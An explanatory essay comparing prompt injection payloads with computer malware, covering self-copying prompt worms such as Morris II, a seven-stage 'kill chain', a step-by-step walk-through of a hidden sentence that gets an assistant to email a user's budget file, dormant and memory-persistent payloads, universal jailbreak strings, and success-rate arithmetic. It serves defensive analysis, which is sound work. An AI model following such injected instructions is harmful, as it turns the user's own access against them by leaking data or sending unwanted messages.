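# Prompt injection payloads and computer malware: where the analogy holds and where it breaks down

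## Prompt injection, malware and the comparison between them

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model treats them as commands from someone it should obey. The payload is the injected text together with whatever it tells the model to do. The text can be a sentence in an email, white lettering on a white web page, or words inside an image or a sound recording. Malware is software that does harm on a computer without its owner's consent. Its two most familiar kinds, viruses and worms, copy themselves. Since 2024, security researchers and AI companies have described prompt injection in the vocabulary of malware, and some payloads now copy themselves from one AI assistant to the next. The comparison is appealing because, if it holds, the methods people have used against viruses since the 1980s might also work against prompt injection.

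### How an assistant comes to obey an email

Before each response, the software around a language model assembles the context, which is all the text the model will work from. In a typical assistant, the context consists of the developer's system instructions, the user's request, notes saved from earlier conversations, and whatever the assistant has fetched for the task, such as emails, documents, web pages, and results from other programs. The developer wrote the system instructions and the user wrote the request, but anyone may have written the rest.

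*The Promptware Kill Chain*, a 2026 Lawfare essay by Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, describes a language model's input as a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), with no boundary in the architecture between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Companies train their models to rank instructions by source, and OpenAI calls its research on this the Instruction Hierarchy. This training makes a model less likely to follow an outsider's instructions but doesn't rule it out.

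OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent, meaning an assistant that can take actions as well as write, to respond to the emails that came in overnight. The software loads the emails into the model's context. One of them comes from an attacker and contains directions to find bank statements and share them with the attacker. The model may follow these directions as though the user had written them. The user has already given the agent access to the mailbox for the task, so the agent needs no further permission to find the statements. All this can happen without anyone clicking on anything or any program on the user's computer changing.

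This is indirect prompt injection, where the payload arrives in content that the assistant fetches or receives, and the user is the victim. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types the payload in. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind the Lawfare essay, dates the direct form to September 2022, when the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. The indirect form followed in February 2023, when Greshake and colleagues used doctored web pages against Microsoft's Bing Chat (*Not what you've signed up for*, 2023). The indirect form scales better for the attacker because one doctored page can reach every user whose assistant fetches it.

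A payload can also lie dormant. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI built an automated attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, to look for injections that would make the company's browser agent carry out long harmful tasks. *OpenAI Acknowledges Prompt Injection Attacks May Never Be Solved* describes one result, an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Nothing happened until the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office message. The agent then came across the email and sent the resignation instead. The email is the carrier, which is a document, message, memory entry or file that holds a payload and can bring it before a model. A payload may never reach the model if no request leads the assistant to open its carrier.

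### Viruses, worms and payloads

The standard definition of a computer virus comes from the electrical engineer Fred Cohen. In 1984 he defined it as a program that infects other programs "by modifying them to include a possibly evolved copy of itself", and he repeated the definition in the journal version, *Computer Viruses* (1987). By his account in *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (1984), he conceived the first virus on 3 November 1983 as an experiment for a weekly security seminar.

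The simple virus he sketched searches for a program file that doesn't yet have its mark and attaches itself to the front of that file. It then does damage if some condition is met, such as a certain date. Finally, it runs the original program, so the user notices at most a slight delay. Each infected program can infect others, and the infection spreads as people share files.

Two features of the definition are relevant to prompt injection. First, the words "possibly evolved" mean that a copy need not be identical to its parent, so something that changes form with every generation can still be a virus. Second, anything that copies itself into a host is a virus, whether or not it does harm. Fred Cohen described a useful virus that would ask permission, compress program files to save disk space and spread as it did so.

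He also held that programs that only travel through networks are not viruses, because they infect nothing. Such programs are usually called worms. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines a worm as malware that spreads on a network by copying itself from one machine to another. A virus runs when someone runs its host program, while a worm typically needs no host program and often no action by the user, although the ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 depended on people opening an attachment.

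The meaning of "payload" changed slightly when the term moved from malware to prompt injection. In work on malware it usually means the harmful part, as distinct from the code that does the copying, while in work on prompt injection it commonly means all of the injected text. The wider meaning suits text better, because instructions to copy and instructions to steal are both just sentences and may appear in the same paragraph.

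Fred Cohen wrote about viruses as programs, but his analysis can extend to English prose. He argued that information used as data is not fundamentally different from information used as a program, because information has meaning only in its interpretation. On his analysis, a virus can spread wherever people share information, recipients can pass it on, and the system is free to interpret what it receives as instructions. An email assistant that reads incoming mail and drafts outgoing mail meets all three conditions. Schneier and colleagues contrast language models with traditional computers that "strictly separate executable code from user data". By Cohen's account, that contrast is too sharp, because the separation has been incomplete on ordinary computers for as long as viruses have existed.

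### Who drew the comparison, and for what purpose

Stav Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built a self-copying prompt that passed between email assistants in a laboratory. They named it Morris II, after the worm that a Cornell student released in 1988. They defined a worm as something that replicates, spreads to new hosts, and carries out some malicious activity with the host's resources, and argued that Morris II did all three without a click from the user. In a later version of the paper, they wrote more cautiously of a "computer worm-like chain reaction". They wanted to shift attention from the single model to the network of applications around it, since most earlier researchers had studied only what an attacker could do to one system.

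Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, used the comparison for a different purpose, to stress the need to educate users. In October 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser in which an agent can act for the user, and Stuckey published a long post on its risks. Willison (2025) quotes and annotates the post in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Stuckey called prompt injection an unsolved problem and wrote that, as with computer viruses in the early 2000s, everyone needed to understand responsible use. Willison doubted that the average user ever learned to avoid viruses, and credited what progress there has been to mobile platforms that tightly restrict what software can do.

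Brodt and colleagues develop the comparison most fully. They think the old parallel with SQL injection encourages people to expect that a good enough filter will fix the problem, and they propose treating prompt injection attacks as a new class of malware called promptware, "a polymorphic family of prompts engineered to behave like malware". These prompts exploit a model to abuse the context, permissions and functions of the application around it. An attack that exploits a conventional software flaw in the same application does not count as promptware, even if it would do identical damage.

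They divide an attack into a "kill chain" of seven stages, at any of which a defender might interrupt it: initial access (the injection), privilege escalation (jailbreaking, or bypassing the model's safety training), reconnaissance of what the assistant can reach, persistence in memory or stored documents, command and control (a channel for new instructions from the attacker), lateral movement to other applications or users, and action on the objective, such as stealing data.

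Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Their counts of those that pass through four or more stages differ. The abstract gives at least 21, the introduction gives at least 15, and the table of totals adds up to 22, with seven in 2024 and fifteen in 2025–2026. The introduction's figure probably covers only 2025–2026. The longest attack went through five of the seven stages.

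In 2023, no attack in the set got past three stages. The growth since then reflects what people had learned to do with a payload more than what criminals were doing with one, because the set is a selection of prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers".

"Lateral movement" is also a broad category. It covers none of the three cases from 2023, three of the twelve from 2024 and eight of the twenty-one since. In three of those eight, an assistant used permissions it already had. In one of these, a calendar invitation led Google Assistant to open Zoom and stream video of the user, which is a serious intrusion, but nothing copied itself. Going by the mechanisms in the paper's table, only two of the eight, AgentHopper and ZombieAgent, involve a payload that reproduces.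 AgentHopper travelled between coding assistants through shared code repositories, and ZombieAgent attacked ChatGPT.

OpenAI has since made the comparison with worms too. On 25 September 2026, the company disclosed that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, had found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files (Cross, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, 2026). OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tool calls. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), GPT-Red found the injections in June, during the training of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI now makes self-replication one of GPT-Red's attack goals so that future models will have been exposed to such payloads before release.

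The company more often compares prompt injection to phishing than to malware. It defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering, the security term for deceiving people. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than crude attempts to override a model's instructions. The choice of comparison affects which defences people try. Someone who thinks of prompt injection as deception is less likely to scan for byte patterns and more likely to limit what an agent can do alone, as a firm worried about fraud limits what one employee can do alone.

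### Text that attacks a model, and malware that uses one

The phrase "AI worm" now has two meanings. Brodt and colleagues use it for prompts that copy themselves between assistants. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) uses it for self-replicating agents that people release to break into computers, which is a different subject.

Guan and colleagues built the clearest example of it, which they published in June 2026. Their worm is a program that breaks into computers through ordinary security weaknesses and installs a freely available language model on any machine with a suitable graphics processor. It then uses the model to study the next target and devise an attack on it. The researchers ran it fifteen times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average it gained elevated access to 23.1 of them and copied itself to 20.4.

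In that design, the attacker uses the model as a tool, and the victims are Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices, none of which needs to run an AI assistant. With Morris II, the attacker subverts the model itself, and a passage of text is what spreads. The defences therefore differ. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the adaptive worm as a distinct case and lists measures that still block its paths: dividing up the network, revoking stolen credentials, isolating infected machines, and patching. Patching Windows does not stop an assistant from following instructions in an email.

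Some attacks begin with prompt injection and go on to install conventional malware. In several of the cases that Brodt and colleagues collected, an injected instruction got an agent to run code on the user's machine, and the code installed a conventional implant that let the attacker keep control. Ordinary malware-detection tools can look for such an implant.

### The argument from analogy

Most of the interest in the comparison lies in an inference that it makes tempting. Laid out in steps, it runs:

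1. Payloads resemble malware in how they enter a system, persist in it and spread from it.
2. Antivirus scanning, patching and quarantine work against malware because malware has certain properties.
3. Payloads have those properties.
4. So scanning, patching and quarantine will work against payloads.

None of the people who drew the comparison states the inference so directly. Schneier and colleagues come close to denying its conclusion, since they hold that nobody can fix prompt injection in current language models and that defenders should assume the payload will get in and try to disrupt the later stages of the attack. Still, parts of the inference are already in practice. OpenAI describes monitors that it can update quickly to block newly discovered attacks, much as an antivirus company sends out new signatures.

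Premise 1 is fairly well supported. The evidence for entry and persistence is good, but there is less evidence for spread, and most of it comes from laboratories.

The argument depends on what premise 2 means by "certain properties". Signature scanning works when copies of a malicious file share a fixed feature that harmless files lack, such as a sequence of bytes or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents). Patching works when the malware enters through a particular flaw in particular code, which the maker can find and rewrite. Guan and colleagues point out that a traditional worm exploits a finite set of vulnerabilities that its author chose in advance, so closing them has been enough to interrupt its spread. Patches may still be applied too late. One had been available for months for the flaw behind WannaCry, the worm that disrupted Britain's National Health Service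 in 2017. Quarantine works when the suspect object can be separated from everything else and does nothing unless the computer runs it. A user can then move it somewhere it cannot run, and keep it for inspection or restoration.

The dispute is over premise 3. A payload is written in natural language, so anyone can reword it without changing its meaning. It gets in because the model follows written instructions, which is also what the user wants the model to do. Once an assistant has read the payload, traces may remain in a summary, a saved memory or a sent email, none of which looks like a suspect file. Each of these facts seems to undermine something that one of the three defences relies on, though how much is partly an empirical question.

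Premise 1 cannot settle this, however well supported it is. Fred Cohen defines a virus by what it does and allows its copies to evolve, whereas a signature identifies a file by what it contains. A self-copying payload could therefore meet his definition and still contain nothing that a scanner could match. Conversely, requiring the user's approval before an agent can send email is a defence that does not depend on premise 3, because a payload that spreads by email would have to get past the user, whatever its wording.

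## What executes the payload

Malware does nothing until a computer runs it. Comparing a prompt injection payload with malware therefore requires first defining what it means to run a paragraph of English.

### Machine code, scripts and text

A processor executes machine code directly. It fetches a number from memory, performs the operation the number stands for, such as adding two values or copying a value to another address, and moves on to the next number. The manufacturer fixes the set of operations, and a number that doesn't stand for any of them causes an error.

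A script or macro needs an interpreter, an ordinary program that the processor runs and that takes the script as its input. The interpreter checks the text against the grammar of the scripting language, works out which operations the text calls for, and performs them. The processor handles the script only as data. Fred Cohen's argument that programs and data do not fundamentally differ rests on this case.

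A language model also takes text as input, but it has no list of operations to look up. It consists of a very large set of numbers, the weights. A program known as the inference engine uses them to calculate a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens in the context. The engine picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. If x is the context and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the response, then

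P(response | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Anything in the context can affect any of these factors. The engine does the same kind of arithmetic whatever the text says, so an injected sentence is a condition that makes some responses more probable and others less so, not a command to the engine. If the model responds with a request to use a tool, other software acts on it. A payload therefore executes in two steps. First the model produces output it would otherwise have been unlikely to produce, and then something outside the model acts on that output.

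### One hidden sentence, step by step

Security researchers have shown that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, according to Fortune (2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's proposal. Someone has added a sentence in white letters at the foot of the last page, telling any assistant that reads it to email the user's budget file to an outside address.

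1. The application fetches the document and extracts its text. The colour of the letters usually disappears at this point, so the hidden sentence looks like any other.
2. The application puts the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the document's text together in one context.
3. A tokeniser converts all of this into a single sequence of numbers.
4. The model calculates probabilities for the response. Without the hidden sentence, a call to the file-reading or email tool would be very unlikely, since the user only wanted a summary. With the sentence there, the probability may be much higher.
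5. Suppose the engine picks the tokens of a tool call. The output is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a file name or an address. So far nothing has happened outside the model.
6. The application's ordinary code parses this text, finds the tool and calls it with the access that the user granted. The email service receives a valid request from the user's own account.
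7. The application adds the result to the context and the model continues. Steps 4 to 6 happen twice here, once to read the file and once to send it. The model may then write the summary, which could be all that the user sees.

Only the developer's code ran, and it worked as intended. The attacker supplied a sentence that changed which tools the code called.

A real payload can be less blunt than this one. OpenAI published a 2025 example that outside researchers had reported to it. The payload looks like a routine office email about a restructuring, with a list of action items, and states that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process.

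A payload can also take effect when the model has no tools. David C's essay *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, describes a recruitment system in which a model judges whether CVs meet a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The model only has to write a different verdict, which takes effect when a recruiter trusts it and acts on it.

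### Prompt injection beside three older attacks

Brodt and colleagues compare prompt injection with three older attacks in which a system runs an outsider's input as commands. SQL injection targets the language that applications use to query databases, script injection targets a programming-language interpreter, and shell injection targets the program through which an operating system accepts typed commands. The table below gives their entries for what executes the input, whether the result is deterministic, and the "blast radius" (how far the damage can reach). It also gives the usual root cause of each attack.

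| Attack | What executes the input | Root cause | Deterministic? | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Database engine | The application joins the input into the text of a query | Yes | The database |
| Script injection | Language interpreter or virtual machine | The application puts the input where the interpreter expects code | Yes | Wide |
| Shell injection | Operating system shell | The application joins the input into a command line | Yes | The whole system |
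| Prompt injection | Model's inference engine | The model receives instructions and content as one sequence | No | The whole application |

The blast radius column simplifies what happens in practice. David C points out that SQL injection can sometimes let an attacker run code as the database server, which extends the damage beyond the database. Prompt injection against a coding agent with terminal access can likewise lead to the attacker's software running on the machine. In both cases, how far the damage spreads depends on the compromised component's permissions.

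The root causes matter more for the comparison with malware. In the first three rows, a developer made a correctable mistake in a particular application. In the last row, the cause is how the model takes its input, so every application built on that model shares it.

### Why SQL injection has a fix

Take a staff directory that looks up phone numbers by surname. A careless developer might build the query by joining pieces of text:

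```
"SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
```

The single quotation marks show the database engine where the surname begins and ends. If someone types O'Brien, the apostrophe closes the surname early and the engine tries to read the remaining letters as SQL. An honest user gets an error message, but an attacker can put working commands after the apostrophe. A parameterised query prevents this:

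```
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = ?
```

The application passes this text and the surname to the engine separately. The engine parses the text as a query in which the question mark stands for a missing value, and the surname can only supply that value. Even if the surname contains valid SQL, the engine only compares it with the names in the table.

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that security professionals misjudge prompt injection when they expect a fix of this kind. SQL injection, cross-site scripting (in which an attacker's script runs in someone else's web page) and buffer overflows (in which excess input spills into memory that controls a program) all involve data that a system wrongly treats as instructions. In each case the system has separate ways of processing data and instructions, so a fix can enforce the separation. A language model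 has no such separation to enforce, because it only predicts the next token. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to some instructions or by marking a passage as data. But the marks are more input to the same prediction, and whether the model follows them depends on its training.

A database engine can match a surname without interpreting it, so it can treat the surname as an opaque value. An assistant can't summarise a document that way, because the content has to affect the summary. Sometimes the user wants the assistant to follow instructions in the content, for example to install a program according to its manual. A rule that the model must ignore every instruction in a document would also block that request.

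Researchers have tried to build something closer to the parameterised query. Brodt and colleagues describe designs that represent instruction tokens and data tokens differently inside the model, which marks each token's origin in a way that an attacker can't reproduce by typing. The model still has to learn how to use that marker. In another design, plan-then-execute, the system plans its sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, before it reads anything from outside. A document then can't add a tool call, just as a surname can't add a clause to the query, but it may still influence the arguments of a planned call, such as the text of an email.

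David C is more cautious than many who cite the NCSC. David C calls it "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be, whereas Brodt and colleagues say outright that no patch can resolve it. Even the weaker claim supports David C's practical suggestion to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its greater authority for the attacker's benefit. Designers should limit what the model can do, and if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for it.

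### Interpreted malware

Prompt injection payloads need a program to interpret them, but that does not by itself make them unlike malware. However, *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026), a critique from the security vendor Kodem, gives the lack of an executable binary as one reason for calling the term "malware" imprecise.

Plenty of malware has no binary of its own. A macro virus travels inside a document as commands in the macro language of a program such as Microsoft Word, which executes them. Melissa, which spread in 1999, was a Word macro that emailed itself to people in the victim's address book. Fileless malware is often a script that the attacker passes directly to an interpreter already on the machine, such as PowerShell on Windows, without saving a malicious program to disk.

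*Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) explains that a virus can't spread by infecting pure data, because nothing executes pure data. But a text file can spread a virus if it contains special sequences that an editor carries out as commands when it opens the file. Whether something counts as pure data therefore depends on the program that opens it, so the type of file is a poor guide to whether it can spread a virus. An email is close to pure data for a program that only displays it, but not for an assistant with tools.

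Fred Cohen formally defines a virus in relation to the machine that interprets it. A set V of symbol sequences is viral for a machine M if, whenever M interprets a member of V, M goes on to write a member of V, possibly a different one, somewhere else on its tape. For example, Windows malware is inert on a device that can't run Windows programs, and a self-copying prompt is inert in a plain text editor. If M is an email assistant together with its model and mailbox, the idea doesn't exclude sequences written in English.

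This is a weak test, however. Spafford complained that the formal definition would also class compilers, editors and file transfer programs as viruses, so two things can satisfy it and have little else in common. The definition also assumes that the machine copies the virus every time, but a model's response can vary between runs.

Interpretation alone, then, doesn't set payloads apart. Two features of this particular interpreter do.

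One difference is that prompt injection payloads have no grammar for commands. Word's macro language has strict rules, and a macro that breaks them produces an error. Anyone who knows the rules can tell which strings are valid programs and where each command starts and ends. English has rules too, but a model doesn't reject text that breaks them, and they don't separate instructions to an assistant from other text. The restructuring email relied partly on a false statement that the assistant had authorisation to process employee profiles. A statement like this in a model's context can make a tool call more likely, whereas a false comment in a database query gives nobody access to anything.

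The other is that a model's training and the rest of the context affect whether it complies with a request, whereas a conventional interpreter carries out any valid command that its permissions allow. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that the planted email initially made OpenAI's browser agent send a resignation letter. After OpenAI retrained the model and strengthened the surrounding safeguards, the agent caught the injection and asked the user how to proceed. Word's closest equivalent is its warning that a document contains macros, which doesn't depend on what the macros would do.

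Both features belong to the model's part of the execution. The application's part is conventional. The application can reject a tool call that doesn't fit the required format or that the user's permissions don't cover.

### Willingness and permission

Brodt and colleagues treat jailbreaking as privilege escalation, the stage of a conventional attack in which an intruder moves from an ordinary account to one with more control. They accept that a language model has no such accounts, and use "privilege" to mean the model's willingness to use abilities it was trained to withhold. The injection alone is enough unless the payload asks for something the model would refuse, in which case the attacker also needs a jailbreak.

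Mahesh Babu, who wrote Kodem's critique, thinks they have put the boundary in the wrong place. He argues that in a working system the boundary consists of the permissions on each tool, the policy checks in the software that connects the model to its tools, the sandbox in which code runs, and the points where a person must approve an action. Many damaging failures involve no jailbreak, because the model behaves as designed and the system around it allows too much. A team that regards the model's refusals as the boundary may put its effort into training and leave excessive permissions in place. Kodem sells application security software, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on its products.

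Babu reviewed the first version of the promptware paper, and the data in the revised version lend the objection some support. One column of the paper's table records how each of the 36 attacks escalated its privileges. Only two entries are role-playing jailbreaks. Ten are "instruction override", which is hard to distinguish from the injection itself. Twelve are "control bypass", three are blank, and the other nine range from obfuscated instructions to tool calls delayed until a later response. The column seems to mix ways around a model's training with ways around the application's controls. Babu asked whether two analysts would classify the same incident the same way, and they might well disagree about this stage.

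Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, illustrates both positions. In November 2024 it lost $47,000 to social engineering, which according to Brodt and colleagues included posing as an administrator. The agent already had the technical ability to transfer the money, so the attacker had to overcome its tendency to refuse, which fits the description of jailbreaking as escalation. Babu would presumably reply that a wallet should not depend on a model's refusals, and that a limit in the payment software would have held whatever anyone said to the agent.

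Permissions determine the impact of ordinary viruses as well as injected payloads, so Babu overreaches by listing this as a difference from malware. The virus Fred Cohen described spreads using the authorisations of each user who runs an infected program, and it doesn't need an administrator's account to start. Cohen also anticipated Babu's main point. He observed that files can't infect a system that can only display them, and he thought this restriction might be practical for mail. A mail system loses that protection when an assistant can both read and send messages.

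Babu's position is better advice for designers, because they can't rely on a refusal that holds only most of the time. David C likewise measures the risk by what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. Refusals still prevent a good deal of harm. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the agent to refuse, although it gives no figures. So Brodt and colleagues describe a real obstacle for attackers, even if "privilege" is a misleading name for it.

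### The comparison with social engineering

OpenAI prefers a comparison based on the model's role in executing the payload. In December 2025 the company wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering on the web, was unlikely ever to be fully "solved", as Fortune reported. In a March 2026 essay, it compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, and some of the lies will succeed. The employer gives the worker rules, but also uses software to cap refunds and flag suspicious emails. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a person in the agent's position would be subject to, and building those.

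This comparison explains the restructuring email better than the malware vocabulary does. The email contains no malformed input or forbidden command. To block it, a filter would have to recognise that its claim of authorisation was false, which OpenAI likens to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

The Decoder calls it misleading to compare prompt injection to social engineering. Social engineering exploits human weaknesses such as trust, inattention and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in the architecture of language models. Employers can train people to resist scams, but only a model's developer can fix the model. The Decoder argues that equating the two shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that it's acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

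The point about mechanism is sound. A clerk who opens a customer's letter knows it isn't a memo from the manager, even if the customer claims it is, because it arrived by a different route. A model gets both in the same sequence and has to infer which is which. Whether the point about responsibility holds depends on how OpenAI uses the comparison. In November 2025 OpenAI advised users to give agents narrow instructions and to check each confirmation carefully, which puts some of the burden on them. The March 2026 essay recommends that developers constrain the agent so that a successful deception does less damage. The Decoder demands a technical fix, but David C argues that there may not be one inside the model.

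The comparison also leaves out payloads that don't deceive in any ordinary sense. Brodt and colleagues describe "universal" jailbreaks, token sequences that researchers found by mathematical optimisation and that defeated the safety training of ChatGPT, Claude and other models. Such a sequence can look like gibberish and wouldn't persuade a clerk to issue a refund. It works because of the model's weights, much as a conventional software exploit depends on details in the code. Training a model to recognise a con artist's stories wouldn't necessarily protect it against such a sequence, but a cap on refunds would limit the loss from either.

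## Why the same payload sometimes works and sometimes does not

The restructuring email worked only half the time, although the email and the user's request stayed the same. Ordinary malware is usually more predictable. If a program deletes a folder when someone runs it today, it will normally delete the same folder on an identical machine tomorrow. We can give only a probability that a prompt injection payload will work, and that probability depends on several separate events.

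### The activation chain

A payload activates when the action it calls for takes place. For this to happen, the application must bring the carrier into the context, the model must follow the injected instruction, and the application must let the resulting action through. The probability of activation is the product of three conditional probabilities, where the bar means "given that":

P(activation) = P(retrieved) × P(followed | retrieved) × P(allowed | retrieved and followed)

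Suppose an assistant opens a doctored email in 30% of sessions, the model follows the email's instruction in 20% of those sessions, and the application allows half of the resulting actions. The payload then activates in 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 3% of sessions. The second and third rates apply only to sessions that passed the previous step. For example, an approval step might stop most clumsy requests and allow most plausible ones, and the plausible ones may also be those that models tend to follow. Testing the approval step on clumsy requests would then underestimate the share of actions it allows.

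Wang and Zhang, of MIT and the University of Chicago, followed a payload through a similar chain. Over 950 runs with five leading models, they planted a unique token and recorded whether each system was exposed to it, stored it, relayed it and acted on it. Every model was fully exposed, and the models differed only at later stages. A single success rate would not have shown where each attack stopped.

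Published success rates usually don't account for whether an agent would retrieve the payload, because testers put it where the agent will read it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of indirect attack attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, and notes that this is not the probability of a breach in real use.

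### Where the variation comes from

Sampling is the only source of variation that is strictly random. The inference engine usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated. Suppose a response could begin with a summary or, with a probability of 5%, a call to the email tool. About one run in twenty will begin with the call, and the rest of the response will build on it. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the engine favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the engine always picks the most likely token. This removes most of the randomness, but tiny rounding differences between runs can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely.

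An injection attempt that has failed can later succeed with identical content, according to BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* (2025). The security company Pangea saw this in a public contest in March 2025, in which more than 800 people made nearly 330,000 attempts. But sampling doesn't make every payload unreliable. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test at the security vendor Forcepoint in which the payload worked every time on an unguarded email summariser. If the malicious response has a probability close to 1, sampling will almost always produce it.

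The probability that a payload works also depends on the rest of the context. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker adapted over several turns. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better in conversations. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode roughly halved the 88% success rate against it. The user was the attacker in these tests, and a conversation offers more tries than a single prompt, so the figures don't carry over to indirect injection. They suggest, however, that the same words can have very different success rates after a different conversation or under a different setting.

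The user's request affects whether a model retrieves a payload, as with the dormant resignation email, and whether it follows the payload's instructions. The request probably also affects how natural those instructions look. For example, an instruction to look up an employee's details fits a question about a new employee process better than a question about lunch.

Search software often selects which documents the model reads. It converts the request and each stored document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, ranks the documents by how close they are to the request, and passes on the top few. If it passes on five, a document carrying the payload has no effect when it ranks sixth. The user can change the ranking by rewording the request, and a colleague can change it by saving a more relevant document. The ranking isn't random, but neither the attacker nor the user can normally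 see it, so the payload seems to them to work or fail by chance.

Finally, the model may change. OpenAI's automated attacker found a technique that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). The model can also differ between two requests on the same day. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, safety classifiers route some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In one prompt injection test, this happened in 23% of all runs and about half of the coding runs. Attacks succeeded at similarly low rates on both models (one of 1,653 runs with Opus 4.8 and four of 5,471 with Fable 5.1), but a payload that suited only one of them would have worked in some runs and failed in others for no visible reason.

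### Persistence and the promise of reactivation

Brodt and colleagues distinguish two ways for a payload to outlast a single response. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the payload sits in a mailbox, calendar or document library and returns to the context only when the application fetches it. In retrieval-independent persistence, the payload gets into the assistant's long-term memory, which the application loads into every conversation whatever the user asks. Of the 36 attacks in their table, nine are retrieval-dependent, including Morris II, and six are retrieval-independent. In one of those six, from October 2024, a web page got ChatGPT to save a memory instructing it to keep fetching new commands from GitHub.

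They write that retrieval-dependent persistence provides "probabilistic reactivation" and that retrieval-independent persistence "guarantees it". The second claim is too strong. A memory entry sets P(retrieved) in the activation chain to 1 for as long as the entry survives, but the model may still ignore it and the application may still block the action. In the same paper, they class the outcome of prompt injection as non-deterministic, which is hard to square with a guarantee. The claim is true if "reactivation" only means that the payload enters the context again, whether or not the model obeys it. In Wang and Zhang's runs, every model was fully exposed to the payload, but the outcome differed between models.

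Windows runs every program on its startup list when the user logs in, which comes closer to guaranteeing activation than an AI assistant's memory does. A payload in memory is still worse for the user than one in a mailbox. A doctored email might come up in one conversation in fifty, whereas a memory entry comes up in all fifty, so a payload with a small chance of activating each time has many more chances to do so.

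### Repeated exposure

If each exposure activates the payload with probability p, and the exposures are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

P(at least one activation in n exposures) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a payload independently has a 5% chance of working on each exposure, the chance that it works at least once is about 40% after 10 exposures and 99.4% after 100.

Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. Few developers publish the figures needed to check this. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2026, only Anthropic's showed success rates for different numbers of attempts. Most of the figures in the table below come from tests by the security company Gray Swan. Those for Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those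 for Opus 4.6 are from VentureBeat, and the rest are from the September 2026 system card. The predictions apply the formula to the success rate for one attempt.

| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Independence predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
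| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

Opus 4.5 is close to the 5% example. Assuming that attempts are independent predicts its result fairly well at ten attempts but badly at a hundred, where more than a third of the attacks expected to succeed had not. The small gap for Fable 5.1 may be due to rounding, since its five successes in 7,124 runs give a rate of 0.07%, which predicts the measured 1.0% at 15 attempts. Five successes are too few to say much about whether attempts are independent.

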